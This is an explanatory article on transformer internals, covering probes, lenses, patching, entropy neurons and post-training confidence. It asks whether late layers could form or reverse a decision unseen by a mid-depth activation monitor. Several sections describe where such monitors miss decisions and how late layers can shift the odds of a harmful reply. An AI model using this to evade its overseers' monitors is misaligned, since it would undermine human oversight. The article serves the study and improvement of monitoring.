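# Late-layer computation in transformers and whether behaviour can hide there

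## How a transformer's layers produce a word and how monitors read them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which in turn slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Some safety monitors inspect the internal numbers partway up the stack for signs of trouble, such as a user wanting help with a cyberattack or the model being about to give a deceptive answer.

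Suppose such a monitor reads layer 22 of an 80-layer model. Could the remaining 58 layers produce or reverse a decision without the monitor detecting it? "Decision" here means any feature of the coming output that someone would want a monitor to catch, such as whether the model refuses a request. Internal monitors matter more now because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

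### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

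The model keeps one vector at every token position, and every layer adds something to it. This vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

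Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which add their outputs to the residual stream. The attention block moves information between positions by reading from the residual streams of other tokens and writing to the current one. A token's vector can draw on itself and earlier tokens, but not on later ones. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are summed. The MLP block handles each position separately. It is a small two-layer network, typically with about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and it transforms the information already at that position.

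Because layers only add to the stream, whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw tentative hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading in a piece of information and writing out its negative, which frees the space for other uses. They noted that such a component might delete information only under certain conditions. Conditional deletion matters more for monitoring, since it would let a late layer cancel an earlier signal on some inputs and leave it alone on others.

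Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the arithmetic. With the numbering shifted slightly, so that h₂₂ is the vector at one position just after layer 22 and F₂₃ is what layer 23 adds to it, the last vector in an 80-layer model is

h₈₀ = h₂₂ + F₂₃ + F₂₄ + … + F₈₀

The monitor reads h₂₂ but not the other 58 terms. Those terms depend on h₂₂, because each layer computes its contribution from the current stream, but they also depend, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions.

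Two steps turn h₈₀ into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix usually written W_U, converts the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = Norm(h₈₀) · W_U

These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so only the differences between logits matter. If two candidate tokens have logits of 5 and 4 and every other token scores far lower, softmax gives them about 73% and 27%. If one late layer then lowers the leading token's logit by 2, the percentages swap. A modest late adjustment can therefore change the word when two candidates are close, but the same adjustment would do almost nothing to a token leading by 10.

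The model then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again to produce the next one. A monitor reading layer 22 can't detect a choice that first forms in layer 75 on the same run. But if the choice shows up in the token drawn, that token becomes part of the input on the next run and passes through layer 22. The monitor may still fail to recognise the choice, or may recognise it too late.

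### Which layers count as late

In what follows, the late layers are the last quarter of a model's layers and the final layers are the last two or three. The late layers are 61 to 80 in the 80-layer example and 37 to 48 in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Usage varies widely in the research literature, where "late" can begin at around 60% of depth or mean only the last layer, so two papers that seem to contradict each other about late layers may be describing different layers.

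Under this definition, the monitor in the opening question leaves middle layers unread as well as late ones. It reads layer 22 of 80, about 28% of the way through the model, and 38 of the 58 layers after that are middle layers by any ordinary usage. The monitor would miss a decision that forms at layer 35, even if late layers played no part in it. A probe at layer 60 would leave only the late layers unread. How much a monitor misses is related to how much late layers do, but it depends heavily on the monitor's position.

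Counting layers may be getting harder. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends the residual stream through the same layers more than once. In such a model, one physical layer sits at several depths, so "the last quarter" has to refer to steps of computation rather than layers.

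### Probes and monitors

The linear probe is the standard tool for reading a layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio took the activations at one layer (the numbers the network computes there for a given input) and trained a simple classifier to predict the image's label from those numbers alone. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b). It learns only W and b, while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a building, which measure the temperature without changing it.

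On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, and the fall was almost perfectly steady from one layer to the next. This surprised the researchers because the training objective does not require the intermediate layers to make the label easy to read.

To answer a yes-or-no question, a probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. An activation monitor is a probe of this sort, or a somewhat larger one, attached to a running model with an alarm threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version scores every token with the same linear formula and averages the scores over the prompt.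 If the average exceeds the threshold, the system can step in before the model carries on generating. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Much of the appeal of probes is that they add only a small calculation to activations the model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompts. Their probes read a single fixed layer, "from the middle of the model", and some evidence supports that choice. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell slightly towards the end. This shows where linear probes work best, but it doesn't show that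 the middle layers settle the model's output.

### The logit lens and activation patching

A probe needs training, and it answers only the question that someone trained it on. The logit lens needs none. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, observed that GPT-2's last step, the one that turns a vector into token scores, can be run on the vector from any layer:

LogitLens(h₂₂) = Norm(h₂₂) · W_U

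This sets F₂₃ to F₈₀ in the full formula above to zero, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 the results were surprisingly sensible. Very early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and somewhere in the middle the lens gave a "pretty good guess" that later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it converged on the correct "oregressive".

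The lens gives sensible results only if a middle layer stores its information in the format that the unembedding expects at the end. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a model with identical outputs in which every layer scrambles the format, so that the lens would show nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was the input token rather than a plausible continuation. To correct for this, they introduced the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes another variant, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the skipped layers with their average first-order effect, estimated once on web text.

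These lenses can show that "Paris" is readable at some layer, but not that anything downstream uses it. Activation patching tests whether it is used by changing the model's activations. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector carried enough information to change it. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

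In one demonstration, the logit lens and patching gave slightly different results. At layer 20, on the token "Tower", the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Patching the same vector into the Colosseum prompt still produced "Paris", so a prediction based only on the top-ranked token would have been wrong.

### Three ways to miss a decision

If a monitor at layer 22 doesn't flag anything and the model then behaves in the way the monitor was meant to detect, there are three possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

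A monitor may read a layer before the model has computed its decision. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text opens with a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter. A second sentence begins "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicts that "plasma" comes next. Under the logit lens, the word ranks low at that position until the very last layers, where it jumps to the top. The information was available much earlier, since the residual stream at the first "plasma" preserved that token unusually well, but the model fetched it late. A probe that looked for the word anywhere in the text could have found it at a modest depth, but would have had no basis for predicting that it came next.

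A later layer may also override a decision that is already present at layer 22. Lincroft and colleagues report a possible case from a workshop in which philosophy students explored Llama-3.1-8B. One student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several layers before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is a single prompt read with the logit lens, and "steward" may only have been a strong association. Still, this kind of reversal is the most serious problem for a mid-depth monitor, because an accurate reading of the middle layer would give the wrong prediction of the output.

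The remaining possibility is that the decision is present at layer 22 and stays in force, but in a form the probe cannot read. In that case, the late layers do not cause the failure. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when probes they had trained on short prompts failed on long ones. They partly fixed it by changing how the probe combines its scores across tokens, so that thousands of harmless tokens no longer outweigh a few suspicious ones. This change did not require moving the probe to another layer.

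The distinction between a decision the model has not yet computed and one that a probe cannot read is less sharp than it looks. Alain and Bengio point out that a network never gains information about its input from one layer to the next; it can only rearrange or lose it. In a transformer, this holds for all token positions taken together, although a single position does gain information through attention. The complete set of vectors at layer 22 therefore determines the logits at layer 80. In principle, a probe could recover any later decision from those vectors, but it might have to be as large as the 58 layers in between because it would have to do their computation. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same image file as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could read it fast enough to notice the lion in time.

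Whether a decision is already present at a layer or made later has to be judged by how much computation is needed to recover it. If a better-designed but still simple probe on the same layer recovers the decision, it is fair to say that the decision was present and the original probe was inadequate. If only a probe that does nearly as much computation as the rest of the model can recover it, the decision comes later for a monitor's purposes. Patching is of limited help here. Swapping in the "Tower" vector changes the answer to "Paris", but that alone doesn't show whether the vector already encodes the city or only identifies the landmark, with the city still to be chosen.

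## What the last layers do to tokens and confidence

Some components in the last layers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, and others change how confident the whole prediction is. Researchers who disagree about whether late layers can change a decision mostly accept these findings, which come from direct logit attribution and related methods. Direct logit attribution divides a token's final score among the layers that contributed to it, without altering the run as activation patching does.

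### Dividing a score among the layers

Suppose an 80-layer model is about to answer a yes-or-no question. Each token has its own column in the unembedding matrix. Call two of those columns u_Yes and u_No, and call the difference between them d. The final normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation, σ. It also applies some learned constants, which researchers usually fold into the unembedding. Apart from a fixed offset, the gap between the two logits is then

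logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (h₈₀ · d) / σ

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Since h₈₀ is the original token vector plus everything the layers added, the gap splits in the same way:

gap = (h₀ · d)/σ + (F₁ · d)/σ + … + (F₈₀ · d)/σ

Layer 80's share is (F₈₀ · d)/σ. A layer's output is a sum over its heads and neurons, so the same formula gives the share of each head or neuron.

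In an invented example, everything up to layer 79 puts the logit for "Yes" 4.0 above the logit for "No", and layer 80 reduces that gap by 1.5, to 2.5. If only these two tokens matter, "Yes" gets a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.98 without layer 80's contribution. Layer 80 makes "Yes" less likely here, but "Yes" is still the leading answer. For "No" to win, layer 80 would have to reduce the gap by more than 4.0. If it reduced the gap by 4.5, for instance, "No" would lead by 0.5 and get a probability of 0.62.

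Attribution credits a layer only with what it sends straight to the output, so if layer 30 writes something that layer 60 reads and turns into "Yes", layer 60 gets the credit. This matters less near the top of the stack, and not at all for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it. A share of −1.5 is also ambiguous, because the layer may have added support for "No" or cancelled part of what an earlier layer wrote in favour of "Yes".

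A component's top tokens can also fail to show its effect on the gap between two tokens. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested GPT-2 Small on 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of France is". In this 12-layer model, the lens showed the country's name becoming prominent in the tenth layer and the capital overtaking it in the eleventh, because of that layer's MLP. Yet when they put the MLP's output through the unembedding by itself, country and capital both had a probability of about zero, so someone who looked only at its top tokens would have concluded that it had nothing to do with capitals. The output was nearly at right angles to both tokens' directions. The small part of it that lay in the plane of the two tokens pointed away from the country and towards the capital, and that was enough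 to swap their ranking.

For late layers, the formula's most important limitation is that it treats σ as a given number, even though σ depends on the whole of h₈₀, including what layer 80 adds.

### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Each neuron in an MLP has an output vector, w_out, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Multiplying W_U by w_out gives one number per vocabulary token. For most neurons in most layers, these numbers show no clear pattern. For some, almost all the numbers are close to zero, but a small group of tokens has large values of the same sign. A neuron with large positive values is a prediction neuron, which raises those tokens' logits when it fires, and one with large negative values is a suppression neuron, which lowers them. The two kinds have opposite skew, so a program can tell them apart using only the model's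 weights.

In GPT-2, the sign of the list reliably indicates whether a neuron promotes or suppresses the listed tokens, because the neuron's activation can hardly go below zero. The sign is less reliable in Llama-style models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two signals and can be positive or negative. In any model, the weights show only what a neuron would do if it fired, not how often it fires or on which inputs.

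Lv and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct capital through GPT-2 Small and found that it dropped sharply at the end of the network. An earlier study of the same kind of task tracked the answer's rank instead, which did not reveal the drop because the answer stayed in first place through the last layers.

The attention heads and the MLP in the last layer both reduce the model's confidence in the answer. Most of the heads attend to the first token of the prompt and promote very common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop. Stopping them from doing this raised the capital's probability just after the attention block from 13.41% to 31.68%. The MLP then pushes the vector towards the mean of all the unembedding columns, weighted by how common each token is. Undoing both effects raised the capital's final probability from 5.53% to 25.93%.

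The drop also appeared in other models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The account of the MLP is weaker because the researchers lacked the training data for the other models and could test it only on GPT-2 models. They call it "anecdotal". The meaning of the drop is also somewhat uncertain. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 Small tends to continue "the capital of France is" with a safe word such as "not", so part of the low figure may reflect uncertainty about how the sentence continues rather than about the capital. With one or two examples, the final drop was fairly slight.

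The way training penalises mistakes probably explains why it would produce a layer that lowers the model's confidence in correct answers. The penalty at each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the earlier gap of +2.5, the penalty is 0.08 if "Yes" is right and 2.58 if it is wrong. Halving the gap to 1.25 raises the first figure to 0.25 and cuts the second to 1.50, which lowers the average penalty whenever the model is wrong more than about 14% of the time. A layer that trims confident predictions can therefore improve the average while making most individual predictions slightly worse.

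### Entropy neurons

The last layer can also reduce confidence without targeting any particular token. In GPT-2's final MLP, researchers had noticed a few neurons with very large output weights and almost no effect on the logits. This was odd because training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, so a neuron that does nothing shouldn't keep large ones. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

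GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. It can be broken down into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix responds to that direction. Ranked from largest to smallest, these values drop sharply at around number 755, so whatever a layer writes into the last dozen or so directions has little direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

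However, anything written into directions that the unembedding does not respond to still affects the output through the final normalisation. The normalisation divides the whole vector by its spread, σ, so writing into these directions increases σ and shrinks the parts that the unembedding does respond to. This moves all the logits closer together and flattens the probabilities.

In the running example, suppose an entropy neuron in layer 80 fires strongly enough to double σ. Its output has a dot product of zero with d, so it favours neither answer. But the gap falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.92 to 0.78. "Yes" would still lead even if σ grew a hundredfold, because dividing a positive gap by a positive number leaves it positive. These neurons need large weights because, to double a vector's length by adding another vector at right angles to it, the added vector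 has to be about 1.7 times as long as the original.

In this run, direct logit attribution gives the neuron a share of zero, because the share is the neuron's dot product with d, divided by σ, and that dot product is zero. The earlier layers' +4.0 becomes +2.0 and the −1.5 becomes −0.75, because the formula divides every contribution by the doubled σ. The shares correctly add up to 1.25, but a researcher who relied on them would miss that the last-layer neuron halved the gap.

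Stolfo and colleagues tested how much of these neurons' effect runs through σ. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this while holding σ fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons they differed a lot, and in some cases holding σ fixed removed most of the effect. The normalisation accounted for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers suspect this is due to differences in architecture and training. In Pythia and Gemma, then, much of these neurons' effect goes through the logits rather than σ, so they act only partly as a volume control.

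One of the strongest of these neurons, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, illustrates their function. After "Mes" in a passage from a web corpus, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence. The neuron activated and reduced the loss. Over many tokens, it made correct predictions slightly worse but kept the loss on confident mistakes from becoming very high.

The same neuron is active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and pasted a second copy after each. GPT-2's predictions become very confident on the second copy, since it can copy from the first. When the researchers kept neuron 2378 from firing above its first-copy average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing confidence considerably. It was responding to attention heads in the sixth and seventh of the 12 layers, which detect the repetition.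 Its activation dropped sharply when the researchers disabled the most important of these heads. The neuron adjusts confidence in the last layer, but the signal that triggers it is in the residual stream by the middle of the network, where a probe could in principle find it.

### What happens without the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the changing σ at each of GPT-2's normalisation steps with a fixed average, one at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could recover. The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. The largest model's average prediction loss rose by only about 0.03 on a cleaned-up test set.

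Switching off any of the three strongest entropy neurons made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86, and the typical mismatch between its predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this increase is too large for the loss of the entropy neurons to explain alone, and suggest that other parts of the network also handle uncertainty less well when their inputs vary in size. The extra training also makes the cause harder to isolate, because it weakened the same neurons even in a comparison model that kept its normalisation.

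The same models give a measure of how far attribution goes wrong in general. The true direct effect of a component c comes from taking it out of the final vector r and running the normalisation again:

direct effect = Norm(r) · W_U − Norm(r − c) · W_U

Attribution instead applies the old σ to c alone. In the running example, the entropy neuron's true effect on the gap is 1.25 − 2.5 = −1.25, but attribution gives 0. Baroni and colleagues compared the true and attributed effects of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 66%. Without normalisation, the difference was exactly zero. The error therefore affects more than a few unusual neurons. Attribution is still useful for spotting a component that adds +4.0 to one answer, but the small shares it assigns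 in a model with normalisation are not very reliable.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

A model that has no information about the next token does best by predicting each token according to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, does roughly this. Its less confident predictions were closer to the token frequencies. They then looked for neurons responsible for this and found some in the final layer, which they call token-frequency neurons, that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

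The test resembled the one for entropy neurons. The researchers took the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training data and subtracted the average to get a direction in logit space. They switched off a neuron and measured the change in loss, then repeated this while holding the logits' position along that direction fixed. For the neurons in question, this removed much of the effect on loss.

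The clearest example in Pythia of a neuron that lowers confidence suppresses common tokens and raises rare ones, though one would expect such a neuron to favour common tokens. This brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies, apparently because the rest of the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

Unlike an ideal entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can change which token ranks first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it adds 0.3 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit. A token ten times as common as its rival then gains about 0.7 on it, which is enough to overturn a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 2.5. Because the neuron adjusts tokens by frequency and not by meaning, it is unlikely to turn a refusal into compliance unless the two were already almost equally likely.

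### Confidence after post-training

These findings come mainly from base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models people use have also been through post-training, which tends to make them overconfident. A natural hypothesis is that post-training breaks the entropy neurons.

Post-training doesn't seem to change the weights of entropy neurons much. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each comparison, the two versions shared eight to ten of these neurons, with nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. That goes a little too far, since they compared weights and not activity. The experiment with repeated text shows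 that these neurons respond to signals from earlier layers, so post-training could change how strongly they activate without changing the neurons themselves.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To measure overconfidence, they counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each produced between 38 and 104 of these confident errors. The post-trained models each produced between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many, depending on the pair. The exact ratios are uncertain, since the paper reports 35 for Qwen3-8B in one experiment and 10 in another, but confident errors increased in all five pairs. Confident correct answers also became more common, though by a much smaller factor.

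In a Llama model whose developers had published every stage of its post-training, the share of confident errors rose at each stage, from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16%, 2.79% and finally 3.83%. Huang and colleagues partly attribute these errors to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The usual loss function keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers, however wide it already is. Capping this reward reduced the number of confident errors in Mistral-7B after eight rounds of training from 2,409 to 1,559. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, but most of the errors remained.

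They then used the logit lens to see where in the network the confidence appears. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the top two tokens stayed at 0.3 or less until layer 26, then rose above 4.0 within three more layers. So the gap widened only after about 85% of the model's depth, for both right and wrong answers.

The base models show the same late jump in confidence as the post-trained models, so post-training did not create it. Mistral's answer settled at about 87% of depth before post-training and 89% after. Post-training changed how many wrong answers go through the jump. The researchers traced only answers that ended at 0.95 or higher, which guarantees a large margin at the end, and they used the plain logit lens, which can understate how much information the middle layers hold. At layer 16 of Mistral, the post-trained model's lens predictions were already far less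 spread out than the base model's, which suggests that the middle layers held more information than they appeared to.

The more important result for monitoring comes from linear probes that Huang and colleagues trained to tell confident correct answers from confident errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, a probe on a preference-trained Mistral scored 0.74 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.80 at layer 31. The probes therefore detected a moderate warning sign a quarter of the way through the model, long before the margin opened. The last layers made the answer look certain but added little to a probe's ability to tell whether it was right. Huang and colleagues say that confident errors give no early warning inside the model, which may be true of the lens curves but doesn't match their probe results.

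### Whether a change in confidence changes behaviour

If a system always takes the top token, dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change its output. But many systems sample tokens according to their probabilities, or act differently when a probability crosses a threshold. The table uses the same invented numbers and adds a system that answers only if its top token has a probability of at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the question to a person.

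| What the last layer does | Gap, "Yes" over "No" | Probability of "Yes" | Top token | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.0 | 0.98 | Yes | Answers |
| Adds −1.5 | +2.5 | 0.92 | Yes | Answers |
| Adds −1.5 and doubles σ | +1.25 | 0.78 | Yes | Passes it on |
| Adds −4.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | No | Passes it on |

A monitor that correctly read "Yes" from a middle layer would be right about the top token in each of the first three rows. But it could not distinguish the rows, even though the chance of sampling "No" rises from 2% to 22% across them.

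The effect is proportionally larger for rare outcomes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting its reply with a word that leads to a harmful answer. Halving the logit gap raises that chance to about 9%, though the same safe word is still the most likely. Someone who sends the same request many times would quickly notice the difference. Once the model has drawn the unlikely word, it may go on to give the harmful answer. Doubling σ has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the temperature, the setting developers use to control how random the output is. Most people would agree that temperature influences behaviour, even though it never changes which token is most likely.

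Real entropy neurons are also slightly less neutral than the one in the example. The directions they write into still have a small effect on the logits through the unembedding, and in Pythia and Gemma more than half of the neurons' effect doesn't depend on σ. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off entropy neurons in the final layer of LLaMA2 7B, the top token changed in very rare cases. This could happen when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits.

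Late sharpening causes the opposite problem. Huang and colleagues took questions on which Mistral had made a confident error and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. In 68% of cases the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Checking whether repeated answers disagree is a common way to catch mistakes, but here it was barely better than guessing. A confidence threshold of 0.95 lets all of these errors through by definition. Among all Mistral's answers above that threshold, discarding the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. A safety rule based on the final probabilities therefore depends on a quantity that the last few layers and post-training have reshaped.

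The confidence a model states when asked is a different quantity from its token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, whose last layer is number 61. They showed the model a question with its own answer and asked for a rating in words, such as "almost certain". By altering activations at different places, they found that the rating forms at the line break just after the answer, around layers 21 to 26. The model then carries it to the position where it must state the rating, and it appears there around layers 30 to 35. Transplanting the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The rating also contained information that the token probabilities did not. So a model's stated confidence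 forms around the middle of the network, where a mid-depth monitor could detect it, while the probabilities that govern sampling keep changing up to the last layer.

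## The view that late layers only finish a decision already made

Some researchers think that much of a model's work is split between the middle and the end of the network, as stated confidence and token probabilities are in Gemma. In their view, the middle layers work out abstract content, such as what the user wants or whether a request is dangerous. Many parts of the network then use that content, and the last layers turn it into the next token. If they are right, any decision worth monitoring exists well before the last layers, which only put it into words.

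The evidence comes mainly from two studies. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) read the contents of Anthropic's Claude models layer by layer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama and Qwen models and measured what changed.

### The Jacobian lens

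Where the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces them with a single matrix that captures their typical effect. Suppose someone nudges h₂₂ slightly at one token position in an 80-layer model. The last vectors at that position and at all later ones then shift a little too. For very small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, so a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

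J₂₂ = average of ∂h₈₀(t′) / ∂h₂₂(t), over all prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h₂₂) = softmax(Norm(J₂₂h₂₂) · W_U)

If J₂₂ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens picks up words the model might say at some point, not only the next one. Averaging over many prompts also removes whatever is specific to one text. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say.

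The lens gives every vocabulary token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Researchers can use these vectors to edit the model's state. In a swap, they measure how strongly the residual stream points along two J-lens vectors, such as those for "spider" and "ant", then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the stream unchanged.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some on Opus 4.6. They took 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100, so their layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

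### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of different layers and found three blocks, which they call sensory (roughly the first third of the layers), workspace (a long middle block) and motor (a short last block). The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

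Four statistics put the boundaries of the workspace at about 38% and 92% of depth.

| Statistic | Sensory layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's actual next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| How sharply the lens scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top token persists across nearby positions (autocorrelation) | Near chance | Highest | Falls back towards chance |
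| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors need | Small | Large | Rises a little further |

The third statistic is the most informative about abstract content. A concept such as "danger" can stay relevant for a whole sentence, whereas the next token changes at every position. The top word tends to persist across positions in the workspace but not in the motor layers.

In one example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "fruit" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top entry switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing.

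In an 80-layer model, the same proportions would put the workspace between about layer 30 and about layer 74. Most of the late layers (61 to 80) would be in the workspace, and only about the last six would be motor layers. A monitor at layer 22 would come before the workspace, so even if the finishing view is correct, it gives no reason to trust a monitor that early. The view supports monitors somewhere between the middle of the model and the start of the motor layers.

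Some evidence for the lower boundary doesn't depend on the J-lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the model's state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. The upper boundary is based on lens readings, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew it somewhat after the fact.

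### What the model does with the middle band

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the prompt never mentions. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer to the one matching the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

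Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, so the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs. If the "spider" vector simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should have started working at the same depth.

The model can also use the same content for several purposes. The same edit, swapping France for China, changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the intended answer first at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but no number swaps did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

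The model's weights fit this account too. In the workspace layers, MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. This ratio is close to one before the workspace and falls again at the end. Neurons that read J-lens vectors are most common early in the workspace, and neurons that write them are most common late in it.

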